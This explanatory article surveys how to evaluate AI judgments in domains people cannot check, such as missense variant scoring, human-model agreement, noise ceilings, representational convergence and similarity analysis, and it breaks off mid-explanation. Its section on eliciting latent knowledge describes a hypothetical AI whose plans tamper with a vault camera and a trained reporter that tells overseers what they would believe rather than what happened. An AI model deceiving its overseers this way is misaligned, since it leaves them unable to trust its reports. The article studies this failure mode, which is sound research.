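# Evaluating whether an AI system's judgments match ours in domains people cannot assess

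## What is being compared when people have no judgment of their own

People usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its answers with their own or with answers that experts wrote in advance. This works for photographs of dogs and for most exam questions. It fails in parts of science, where a model can answer questions on which people have no opinion and no result to look up. Researchers have developed several substitutes for this comparison. Some measure whether a system agrees with people and others measure whether it is right, and the two are easy to confuse.

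Genetics supplies a clear case. A missense variant is a change in a gene that swaps one amino acid of a protein for another. Many are harmless and some cause disease. Brandes, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model*, scored all of the roughly 450 million possible missense variants in human proteins with a model named ESM1b. ESM1b learned from about 250 million protein sequences through a fill-in-the-blank exercise, in which it had to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. The score for a variant is a log-likelihood ratio:

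score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(usual amino acid)

Both probabilities come from the model's prediction for that position in the protein. Brandes and colleagues set the threshold at −7.5. Because the score is a natural logarithm, this means the model gives the substitute about 1/1,800 of the original's probability. Among variants that already had a trusted label, this threshold correctly classified 81% of the disease-causing ones and 82% of the harmless ones.

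Suppose a variant without a label scores −11. A biologist may know some rules of thumb about the two amino acids, but has no intuition about this swap at this position to check the score against. Usually there is no laboratory result either. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of missense variants across about 4,000 disease-associated genes have no settled classification. Google DeepMind (2023), using a narrower count of 71 million possible variants, reported that its model AlphaMissense had classified 89% as either likely harmful or likely harmless, while human experts had confirmed 0.1%.

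### Agreement and accuracy

A *representation* is the internal state, usually a list of numbers (an *embedding*), that a system forms in response to an input. A *judgment* is the system's output when someone asks it to decide, rank, predict or evaluate. ESM1b's embedding of a protein is a representation, and the −11 it outputs is a judgment.

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems organise the same inputs in the same way internally. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea through cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where it has half a dozen names. *Behavioural alignment* is the degree to which two systems give the same outputs, including the same errors. *Accuracy* is agreement with the truth, regardless of what people judge to be true.

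*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an old finding that shows how these differ. An adult pours equal amounts of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one while young children watch, and the children believe the tall glass holds more. Suppose a model answers the same questions and is meant to match these children.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
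| **Same answer as the children** | Two identical glasses, filled to the same line: "equal" | Short glass and tall glass: "the tall one has more" |
| **Different answer** | Short glass and tall glass: "equal" | Short glass and tall glass: "the short one has more" |

An evaluator needs the children's answers to tell the rows apart and a measuring jug to tell the columns apart. For the variant that scored −11, the evaluator has neither, so they can't make either distinction.

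Real models turn up in the awkward cells all the time. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 vision models 80 silhouettes to name, with sixteen possible labels, and compared each model with ten people who had named the same silhouettes. Their measure was error consistency, which captures whether two observers go wrong on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would produce:

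κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a model agree on an image here when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four of them shared people's errors as closely as people share each other's. LLaVA-1.5-7B never reached human accuracy, yet its errors were the most human-like of the seven open vision-language models. The test used only 80 silhouettes, and models that looked human-like on one of the study's tasks often didn't on another. Still, the four more accurate models with human-like errors, led by Claude Opus 4.6, are enough to refute the idea that a model must become less like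 us as it gets better.

A chemistry study shows the problem with treating people's answers as the truth. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested language models and 19 chemists on chemistry questions. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have long since overtaken, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. A model that matched that chemist's every answer would have scored only about half as high as o1-preview.

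### Why a direct check fails

People have no intuitions about some questions, such as whether a protein's embedding is sensible. Some mutations are also new to medicine, and BIST's *AI learns from the tree of life to support rare disease diagnosis* (2025) points out that there are no case histories to consult for a condition with a single known patient. Without intuitions, we can't test whether a model agrees with people, but we can sometimes still test whether it is accurate. For example, Brandes and colleagues didn't need anyone's intuitions to score ESM1b on 36,537 variants from ClinVar, a public database of clinical classifications.

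Medicinal chemists, by contrast, will readily pick which of two molecules they would rather pursue, but no *answer key* (a set of trusted correct answers) records which would have made the better drug. We can therefore test whether an AI system agrees with the chemists, but not whether its picks are correct. Open-ended tasks lack an answer key for a different reason. Huyen notes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that they have too many correct responses for anyone to list.

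When the right answers are known for only some cases, a model's accuracy on those cases may not carry over to the rest. popEVE, a model from Harvard and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, ranks the variants in a patient's genome by how damaging they are likely to be. Its developers tested it on data from more than 31,000 families of children with severe developmental disorders. BIST reports that when a causal mutation was already known, popEVE ranked it as the most damaging in the child's genome 98% of the time. Doctors care about how well it does for the families with no diagnosis, which this figure doesn't measure. Those cases may well be harder, since everyone else has failed to diagnose them.

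Finally, a check may exist but take more time or skill than people have. Reclassifying an uncertain genetic variant as disease-causing takes 19 months on average, according to *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, cite a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and concluded that they could not certify it. Terry and colleagues also distinguish verifying an output from understanding it. A person can do one without the other. For example, a computer can confirm every line of a proof that no reader follows.

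Of these obstacles, cost is the most likely to shrink. Tejura and colleagues measured the effects of 62,215 variants in ten genes using assays that test thousands of variants at once, and added published measurements for thirty more genes. Combining these data with prediction models' scores let them classify 75% of the 16,115 uncertain variants in the forty genes. On variants that already had a known classification, the method contradicted it less than 1% of the time. The forty genes are only about 1% of the genes that matter in the clinic, so most uncertain variants remain uncertain.

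### Whose judgment counts as ours

Even if people could judge a case, it would matter what they knew when they did. *Current judgment* is what people would say about a case now, with what they already know. *Informed judgment* is what they would say after learning the relevant concepts and seeing the relevant evidence. The standard example is AlphaGo's best-known move, Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program played against the champion Lee Sedol. Terry and colleagues recall that the move surprised Go experts at first, and that detailed analysis then showed it was excellent. AlphaGo would have scored worse for this move on a test against current judgment.

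"Ours" can also refer to the standards people use to settle a question, regardless of their intuitions about the answer. Clinical geneticists have such a standard for genetic variants, and they can accept its verdict on a variant even if they have no intuition about it. As Tejura and colleagues describe it, experimental results, the output of prediction models, the variant's frequency in the population, its inheritance within families and the patient's symptoms each add points if they suggest the variant is harmful and subtract points if they suggest it is harmless. A variant is classified as pathogenic if it totals 10 or more, likely pathogenic at 6 to 9, uncertain at 0 to 5, likely benign at −1 to −5, and benign at −6 or below.

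Each meaning needs its own test. Researchers can measure alignment with current judgment by asking people and comparing their answers with the model's. For informed judgment, they have to teach people first and then ask again, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters and the program AlphaZero. For standards, they have to gather the evidence that the standard requires and check whether the model's answer holds up. This last test can be partly circular, because the points that determine the verdict on a variant can include points from prediction models like the one being tested. Brandes and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their main clinical comparison. They kept only 19 of the 46 methods they considered, and excluded those that had learned from clinical databases or used a variant's frequency as an input.

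*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) imagines a meeting between a 16th-century alchemist and a 21st-century chemist. Both know the same materials well, but if the chemist demonstrates a reaction, the alchemist will probably draw the wrong lesson because the two organise the physical world differently. If we graded the chemist against the alchemist's current judgment, the chemist would fail, but the chemist would pass if we used the judgment the alchemist would have after a few years of chemistry lessons. When people evaluate a scientific model whose answers look strange, they don't know beforehand whether they are in the position of the alchemist or the chemist.

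Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with human similarity judgments. They concluded that alignment with people is often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary. That is good evidence about everyday images, where human representations are accurate. They say the benefit depends on that accuracy, but there is no human representation for protein embeddings to match.

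*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) draws what humans know (H) and what a machine knows (M) as two overlapping circles. Ordinary comparison works in the overlap, M∩H. H−M is what only people know, and M−H is what only the machine knows, which is where a scientist would hope to find something new. The study uses chess partly because the truth is much easier to check there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

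The picture slightly overstates what the machine knows, because it counts everything inside M as knowledge. In practice, a model's mistakes also lie outside H. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to associate the word "wolf" with the snow in the background of wolf photographs. To someone who couldn't recognise a wolf, that rule would look the same as a real discovery about wolves, because both are patterns that the machine relies on and people don't.

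### How far people agree with one another

Even where people have judgments, a model can't agree with all of them if they disagree among themselves. The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement any model could reach given that disagreement. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes how to estimate upper and lower bounds for it. The upper bound is the agreement reached by the single set of answers that best fits everyone in the study, which no model can beat. The lower bound is calculated by leaving one person out, finding the best answers for everybody else, and measuring how well those answers predict the missing person's, then averaging the results after doing this for each person. A perfect model of the group should score between the two bounds.

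The ceiling on agreement can be surprisingly low, even among experts. In the survey behind *The use of 2D fingerprint methods*, 143 experts answered yes or no to whether the molecules in each of 100 pairs were similar. For 38 pairs, fewer than a tenth said yes, and for 21 pairs, at least nine tenths did. The experts were more divided on the other 41. If they split 60 to 40 on a pair, a model can agree with at most 60% of them.

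Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, asked chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose between pairs of molecules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, chemists agreed with each other at 0.40 in one preliminary round and 0.32 in another. When they saw the same pair twice, they agreed with their own earlier choices at only about 0.6. A model that perfectly matched any one of these chemists would therefore reproduce a good deal of noise in that chemist's choices.

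For this reason Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that raw scores for agreement between models and people mean little without a human baseline. When they distorted photographs severely enough, people's accuracy fell to chance and their errors largely stopped overlapping. A model can't be "aligned with people" on such images because people have no shared response to them. The human ceiling can therefore show whether people share a judgment at all. If their answers to a scientific question agree no better than chance, they have no common judgment on it, and a low score for the model is uninformative. On the milder distortions people did agree, and no model came close to the human ceiling. Athreya and Malladi found four models that reached it, but they used a different task and a set of models that included the leading commercial ones.

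The chemists' disagreement limits how well a model can imitate chemists, but it doesn't limit how well a model could pick drugs.

### Concepts before values

Two parties can also use the same word for different things. Rane and colleagues give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist discussing "motion". The Aristotelian means changes of quality and the Newtonian means how projectiles move, so neither can assess the other's claims by their own standards. Likewise, the child and the adult with the two glasses will struggle to agree on a fair division of juice, even if neither is greedy.

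Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) turned this into a formal argument in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone wants from what they do. The standard method estimates P(R | ζ), the probability that a person who took path ζ was pursuing rewards R, assuming the person planned with the true map of the world, T. But people plan with simplified maps. Someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and an observer who assumes they do know will conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle. Rane and colleagues propose estimating the rewards and the person's own map, T̃, together, as P(R, T̃ | ζ).

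They also derive a bound on how much worse the naive observer can do:

performance gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest mismatch between T and T̃)

R_max is the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so in the worst case a small error about someone's concepts could become a very large error about their wishes.

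In the simulations, a walker prefers one of two goals, but in some mazes the only way to reach it is through gaps the walker hasn't noticed. The walker therefore ends up at the other goal in two mazes out of three. The standard method inferred with confidence that the walker preferred that other goal, while the joint method identified the walker's actual preference. A hundred people watched the same routes, and their inferences were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

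The title slightly overstates the result. The successful observer allowed for the possibility that the walker had a different map, but never adopted that map. So an observer first needs to know which concepts the other party is using. This was easy in the mazes because the observer had the full map and the walker had part of it. With a scientific model, the human observer may be the one with the incomplete map.

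The variant that scored −11 is an example of this problem. ESM1b's score measures how improbable a substitution is, given the proteins that evolution has produced. A geneticist who calls a variant pathogenic means that it causes disease. The two are correlated enough for the threshold to work about four times in five, but they are different concepts, which may explain some of the disagreement between the model and clinicians. popEVE's developers aim for something closer to the clinical meaning. Harvard Medical School describes popEVE's score as indicating how likely a variant is to cause disease.

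### The kinds of evidence

With no direct check available, researchers rely on the following kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it compares | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | A model's behaviour with what a theorem allows | The theorem's conditions hold for the real model |
| Comparison of representations | Which items people group together with which items the model places close together | People can judge how similar the items are |
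| Search for known concepts | A model's internal states with concepts people already have | A concept that researchers can find is one the model uses |
| Consistency check | A model's answers with each other, or with a known law | The rule holds in every case tested |
| Judges who cannot verify the answer | The judges' verdicts with an answer key hidden from them | The result carries over to questions that have no key |
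| Teaching people | People's answers before and after they study the model's | The learners grasped a concept and aren't just copying |
| Studies of expectations | The agreement people expect with the agreement researchers measure | Someone can measure the real agreement |
| Later experiment or proof | An earlier prediction with the eventual result | Settled cases resemble the unsettled ones |

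## Theory: what can be inferred without an answer key

Theorists can work out some limits of these checks before any experiment. A model can arrive at the same answers in different ways, and two judges can agree because both are right or because they make the same mistakes.

### The same answers by different steps

Insertion sort and bubble sort both put a list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Bubble sort passes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a pass needs no swaps. Starting from 4, 1, 3, 2, the first insertion produces 1, 4, 3, 2, while the first pass of bubble sort produces 1, 3, 2, 4. Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4, and their results match on every other list too, so nobody can tell from the final output which one ran. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*,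 meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

The hidden difference can matter once conditions change. If someone interrupts bubble sort and insertion sort after the first pass, only bubble sort is certain to have put the largest item last.

It is also hard to say exactly what makes two procedures different. *Intensional Constructed Numbers* (2017) describes an algorithm as a class of "similar" programs that compute the same function, and concedes that a precise definition might make insertion sort and bubble sort the same algorithm. The same difficulty arises in asking whether a model reasons "the way we do", because the answer depends on which differences between the steps count.

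Neural networks also have this problem. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to their data and still have dissimilar representations. Conversely, Muttenthaler and colleagues note that systems with similar representations early in processing can diverge later and produce different outputs. A high score for behavioural alignment therefore doesn't establish representational alignment, or vice versa.

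The sorting procedures at least agree on every possible list. Evaluators can test models on only some inputs, so two models that agree on every tested input may still differ on others.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about this second gap. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and people watch the predicted video to judge whether the diamond is safe. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but the system must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly, and that information is its *latent knowledge*.

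To find out what an AI system knows, developers could train an additional output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest elsewhere. However, two very different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly.

The *direct translator* converts the system's own picture of the situation into human terms. The system might track what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the phrase that fits. The *human simulator* outputs what a person would conclude from the video. If a plan fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Wherever people can see what happened, the two give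 identical answers, so no test on those cases can tell them apart. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, training favours the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

The same could happen with genetic variants. Suppose developers train a reporter on clinicians' classifications. One possible reporter outputs what the variant does in the body, and another outputs the verdict a clinician would reach from the published evidence. Both would match ClinVar's labels well, but the second would match them slightly better where the labels are wrong.

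Several obvious repairs fail, at least in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues consider installing more cameras, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a human simulator can ignore much of that state. But a reporter could use the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations consistent with what people can see, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary more without being more informative. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the general worry that a search for any mapping from the system's model of the world to ours may just find the human simulator.

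Christiano and colleagues treat a training method as a failure if they can describe one plausible way for it to go wrong. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a simulator, but give little evidence of how often it would. They find it plausible that honest translation is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, and researchers are still working on the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get around it by varying the quality of oversight during training, telling the model which quality applies, and asking it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator took part in training, so the method relies on the model generalising correctly to one.

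Researchers can distinguish the two reporters only in cases where people are wrong or uninformed and someone else knows the answer. They can create such cases by hiding evidence from the judges, or wait for an experiment to provide them.

### The case for shared concepts

Honest translation is easier if the model's concepts resemble ours. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the structure of the world leads different capable learners to much the same concepts. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that, if the hypothesis is true, most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into the internal terms of a strong AI system.

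Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the related claim that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They propose that three pressures drive this convergence. The more tasks a network has to perform well, the fewer representations are good enough. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

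They also give a proof for an idealised world. Consider a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Under mild conditions, it ends up with embeddings f whose inner product measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict:

f(x) · f(y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ] + constant

If two things each appear in 10% of scenes, chance predicts that they appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 2%, the logarithm of the ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose one model learns from photographs and another from text. If each event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and no two events produce the same photograph or the same sentence, then the frequencies are the same in both media, and both models learn the same similarities, apart from the constant. Huh and colleagues tried this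 with colours, and the similarities they derived from images and from text both roughly reproduced the layout of human colour perception.

Real observations lose information. The caption "A dog in a park" fits millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together, as the theory would predict. This loss of information could also be a problem for genetic variants, because a model trained on amino-acid sequences and a doctor examining a patient have very different records of the same mutation.

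Their argument applies only to systems that must do well at many tasks, and they name protein-structure prediction as a narrow task where a system might rely on shortcuts or on representations "detached from reality". *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also emphasizes variety. Its theorem implies that convergence can occur as long as the tasks together span the space underlying the data. On either account, a protein model trained on one task is a poor candidate for convergence, although researchers have measured some convergence among scientific models.

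There is plenty of evidence that vision and language models converge, but researchers disagree about what it means. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by finding each image's nearest neighbours in two models and counting how many the models shared. Models that solved more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Better language models also shared more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between one and two of the ten neighbours compared for each item. This is well above chance, which would give about 0.01 if there were a thousand items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the overlap is strong.

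Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which size alone can raise such scores. Wider models, which have longer embeddings, look more alike by chance on measures that use all the distances between items. Deeper models offer more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair: two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that, for example, images met the wrong captions. They used the shuffled scores to set a threshold c and rescaled the real score s:

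calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Models still became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question and that the rival studies applied tests of different strength. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise distinguishes agreement about which items are related from agreement about the distances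 between them.

For an evaluator, the cause of the similarity between models matters more than its exact size. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a global measure. Untrained models have learned nothing, so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture. The convergence that remained after training was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. The objection seems right, because models that learned from the same data with similar architectures could converge on the same misconceptions.

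### The case for alien concepts

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth reads him as basically rejecting natural abstraction and expecting AI systems to use concepts with no good human equivalent, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being right. If it is right, methods that look for human concepts inside a model would find rough correlates at best, and these would not generalise well.

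In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects noticeable overlap between an AI's concepts and ours when the concepts serve only to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts tied to action, and much less still for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". A chemistry model might then share our concept of electric charge but have no equivalent of "a promising molecule", which depends partly on what chemists can make and what they want it for.

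Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, approach the question through the philosophy of language. In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and finds a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name, or it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so thoroughly that we wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for. Output in English wouldn't tell us which it was, because "Lucie is high risk" need not mean the same thing when the system outputs it as when we say it.

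One reply, from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, is that a patient interpreter can always find a translation. Cappelen and Dever answer that we may recognise that a system sorts things intelligently and still have no category that sorts them the same way. The interpreter's method also relies on the speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither. These arguments show that alien concepts are possible, but not that any existing model has them. Cappelen and Dever themselves observe that people build these systems to draw distinctions people care about, such as malignant versus benign.

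They also suggest two ways to cope. *Bridging* means finding the closest thing we can say, much as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. *Integration* means adopting the system's concept. Defining "gloobish" as whatever makes the system's red light flash would only give us a word we don't understand. To acquire the concept, we would have to use the word so that it means what the system's signal means, and nobody knows exactly what that takes for an AI system.

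An evaluator can check accuracy without solving any of this. If the red light flashes for only some towns, and lifespans later fall only in those towns, the system has found something that predicts deaths, even if we can't translate it. People would still struggle to foresee where the pattern will stop holding, which they would need to know for cases unlike those towns.

### What agreement alone reveals

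Without an answer key or a later outcome to check against, evaluators often resort to comparing several judges, who could be people, models or a mixture. They can calculate how much to infer from the judges' agreement.

Take two judges who answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies p₁ and p₂. Assume their errors are independent, so that learning whether one judge is right says nothing about the other. With only two possible answers, the judges agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Their agreement rate a is therefore

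a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this, subtracting 1 and factorising gives

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a judge's edge over guessing. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin, 1 for someone who is always right and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

If two judges agree 82% of the time, their edges multiply to 0.64. This one equation can't determine both accuracies, since both judges could be right 90% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 82% of the time.

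A third judge helps a great deal. Suppose all three pairs agree 82% of the time and all three judges are equally accurate. Then (2p − 1)² = 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 or −0.8, and each judge is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The assumption of equal accuracy isn't even necessary. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the three edges, then

e₁² = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃)

and the three agreement rates supply everything on the right. Rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, for example, imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, or else 10%, 20% and 30%.

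More agreement data from these judges can't remove the remaining ambiguity, because reversing every answer leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. People usually resolve it by assuming that the judges are better than chance. A very small answer key would also help. If a judge is equally likely to be one who is right 90% of the time or one who is right 10% of the time, a single correct answer on a known case makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is the more accurate one.

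The assumption of independent errors is much harder to defend. If errors can be related, the formula gains a term:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) + 4c

Here c is the covariance between the two judges being right, or how much more often they are right together than they would be if they were independent. For two identical copies of one model, c = p(1 − p), and the right-hand side becomes (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) = 1. The copies agree 100% of the time whatever their accuracy, so a thousand copies would be no better evidence than one.

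Partial copying does damage too. All the pairs below agree on 82% of questions.

| First judge's accuracy | Second judge's accuracy | How their errors are related |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Independent |
| 100% | 82% | Independent |
| 10% | 10% | Independent |
| 50% | 50% | The second copies the first on 64% of questions and tosses a coin on the rest |

Judges can share errors without any contact, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every judge gets the easy half of a true-or-false test right and guesses on the hard half. Each is 75% accurate, and any two agree 75% of the time. Someone who assumed independent errors would calculate from that agreement rate that each judge is about 85% accurate, and would be most wrong about the hard questions, where the judges are guessing.

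Agreement between two independent judges is better evidence that they are right when there are more than two possible answers, because judges who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. Having more possible answers doesn't help if the same flaw in the judges' data leads them to the same wrong answer.

The convergence debate matters here because the reason models have similar representations affects what their agreement shows. If both models have captured how the world works, they will agree because they are right, but if the similarity comes from using the same protein databases and similar architectures, they will share errors. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from agreement rates alone. Error consistency, the measure that Athreya and Malladi used on silhouettes, can detect shared errors, but calculating it requires each judge's accuracy and therefore an answer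 key. Without one, evaluators can look for judges that are less likely to share a flaw, such as a sequence model and a physics simulation, or test whether each model's answers obey rules that must hold whatever the correct answers are.

### Whether to train models on human judgments

If agreement with people is such weak evidence of accuracy, training a model to agree with them more might do harm. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that it can. They object to training on observed human behaviour before a model is released, as when developers reward a language model for answers that people prefer. They would rather align models with explicit principles, or inspect and correct them after training.

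Their central point comes from survey statistics. Random sampling error shrinks as more people answer, but many other errors don't. Some people never enter the sample or refuse to answer, the questions may measure the wrong thing, and important influences may go unrecorded. If medicinal chemists as a profession undervalue some class of molecule, asking ten times as many chemists will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. People's preferences may also shift in response to the AI systems they use, changing what developers are trying to match.

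Rodemann and colleagues add that, in science, human judgments are a selected sample, because people can only report on what they perceive and care about. That sample is unrepresentative if a model is meant to cover more of nature, and if the model is meant to cover only human concerns, there is little reason to expect it to generalise further. Bias from any form of alignment could also distort the relationships between variables that scientists hope to learn from a model. They cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed the version of AlphaGo that was trained on them.

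The Go example shows that human data can hold a system back, but Go has rules that determine who wins. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from the results of millions of games instead of from human examples. A protein model has no comparable source of feedback.

Their own case study is weaker support than it looks. They compared two ways of choosing each next word from the same language model, GPT2-XL. The first method scored 87 and the second 83 on an automatic measure of resemblance to human writing. Human evaluators preferred the second, 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency, and it also scored better on a measure built on explicit criteria. The result is a good reason not to equate resemblance to human text with quality, but it hardly shows that human judgment is a bad guide, since human judgment exposed the problem.

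The best reply is that human judgments also carry information about the world, and a model with little data may need that information. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted an image model's representations to fit people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, while preserving the local similarities the model had already learned. The adjusted representations matched human perception better and improved performance on several vision tasks.

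A standard formula shows when the trade is worth making:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose human judgments are off by a consistent 0.1 and have negligible noise, so their squared error is 0.01. An unbiased experiment with a variance of 1 per measurement has a squared error of 1/n after n measurements, so the human estimate is closer to the truth on average until the experiment passes 100 measurements. Combining the two can do better than either, provided the weight on human judgment falls as measurements accumulate. Human bias is probably small in everyday vision, but for questions on which chemists or geneticists have only vague intuitions, estimating the bias requires at least some cases with known answers.

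## Comparing how people and models group things by similarity

A chemist may well be able to judge which molecules resemble each other, but not the 768 numbers that the chemistry model MoLFormer produces for each one. Researchers can therefore compare which items a person and a model each treat as alike. The usual method is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which began in neuroscience as a way to compare brain activity with computer models. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), RSA describes each system by a table of the distances between its responses to the same set of items.

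### From two tables to one number

In RSA, researchers choose a set of items, make a table for each system recording the similarity of every pair, and then correlate the two tables. The entries might come from a person's ratings or from distances between a model's embeddings. Because RSA compares only the tables, it can compare two models even if their embeddings have different lengths and no number in one corresponds to any number in the other.

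Suppose an expert and a model each rank the six possible pairs of four molecules, from most similar (1) to least similar (6).

| Pair | Expert's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol and propanol | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Methanol and ethanol | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Methanol and propanol | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Propanol and benzene | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethanol and benzene | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Methanol and benzene | 6 | 5 | 1 |

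The squared differences add up to 4. With m pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89

Researchers often compare how people and models rank similarity because the two use different scales. A person might rate similarity from 1 to 7, while a model's distances could run from 0 to 400. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

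The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The six pairs aren't independent, since each molecule appears in three of them. A standard test for chance shuffles the molecules' labels and recalculates the correlation, but four molecules have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect score could arise by chance one time in 24. Most of the agreement also comes from benzene, which the expert and the model both rate as unlike the three alcohols. Without benzene, only three pairs remain and the correlation drops to 0.5.

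### Picking the odd one out

People use rating scales differently, and rating thousands of pairs is tedious. Psychologists often show people three pictures instead and ask which is the odd one out. The choice reveals which two items the person considers most alike. To get a prediction from a model, researchers take the similarity S between each two of the three embeddings and apply a *softmax*, which turns any set of numbers into probabilities:

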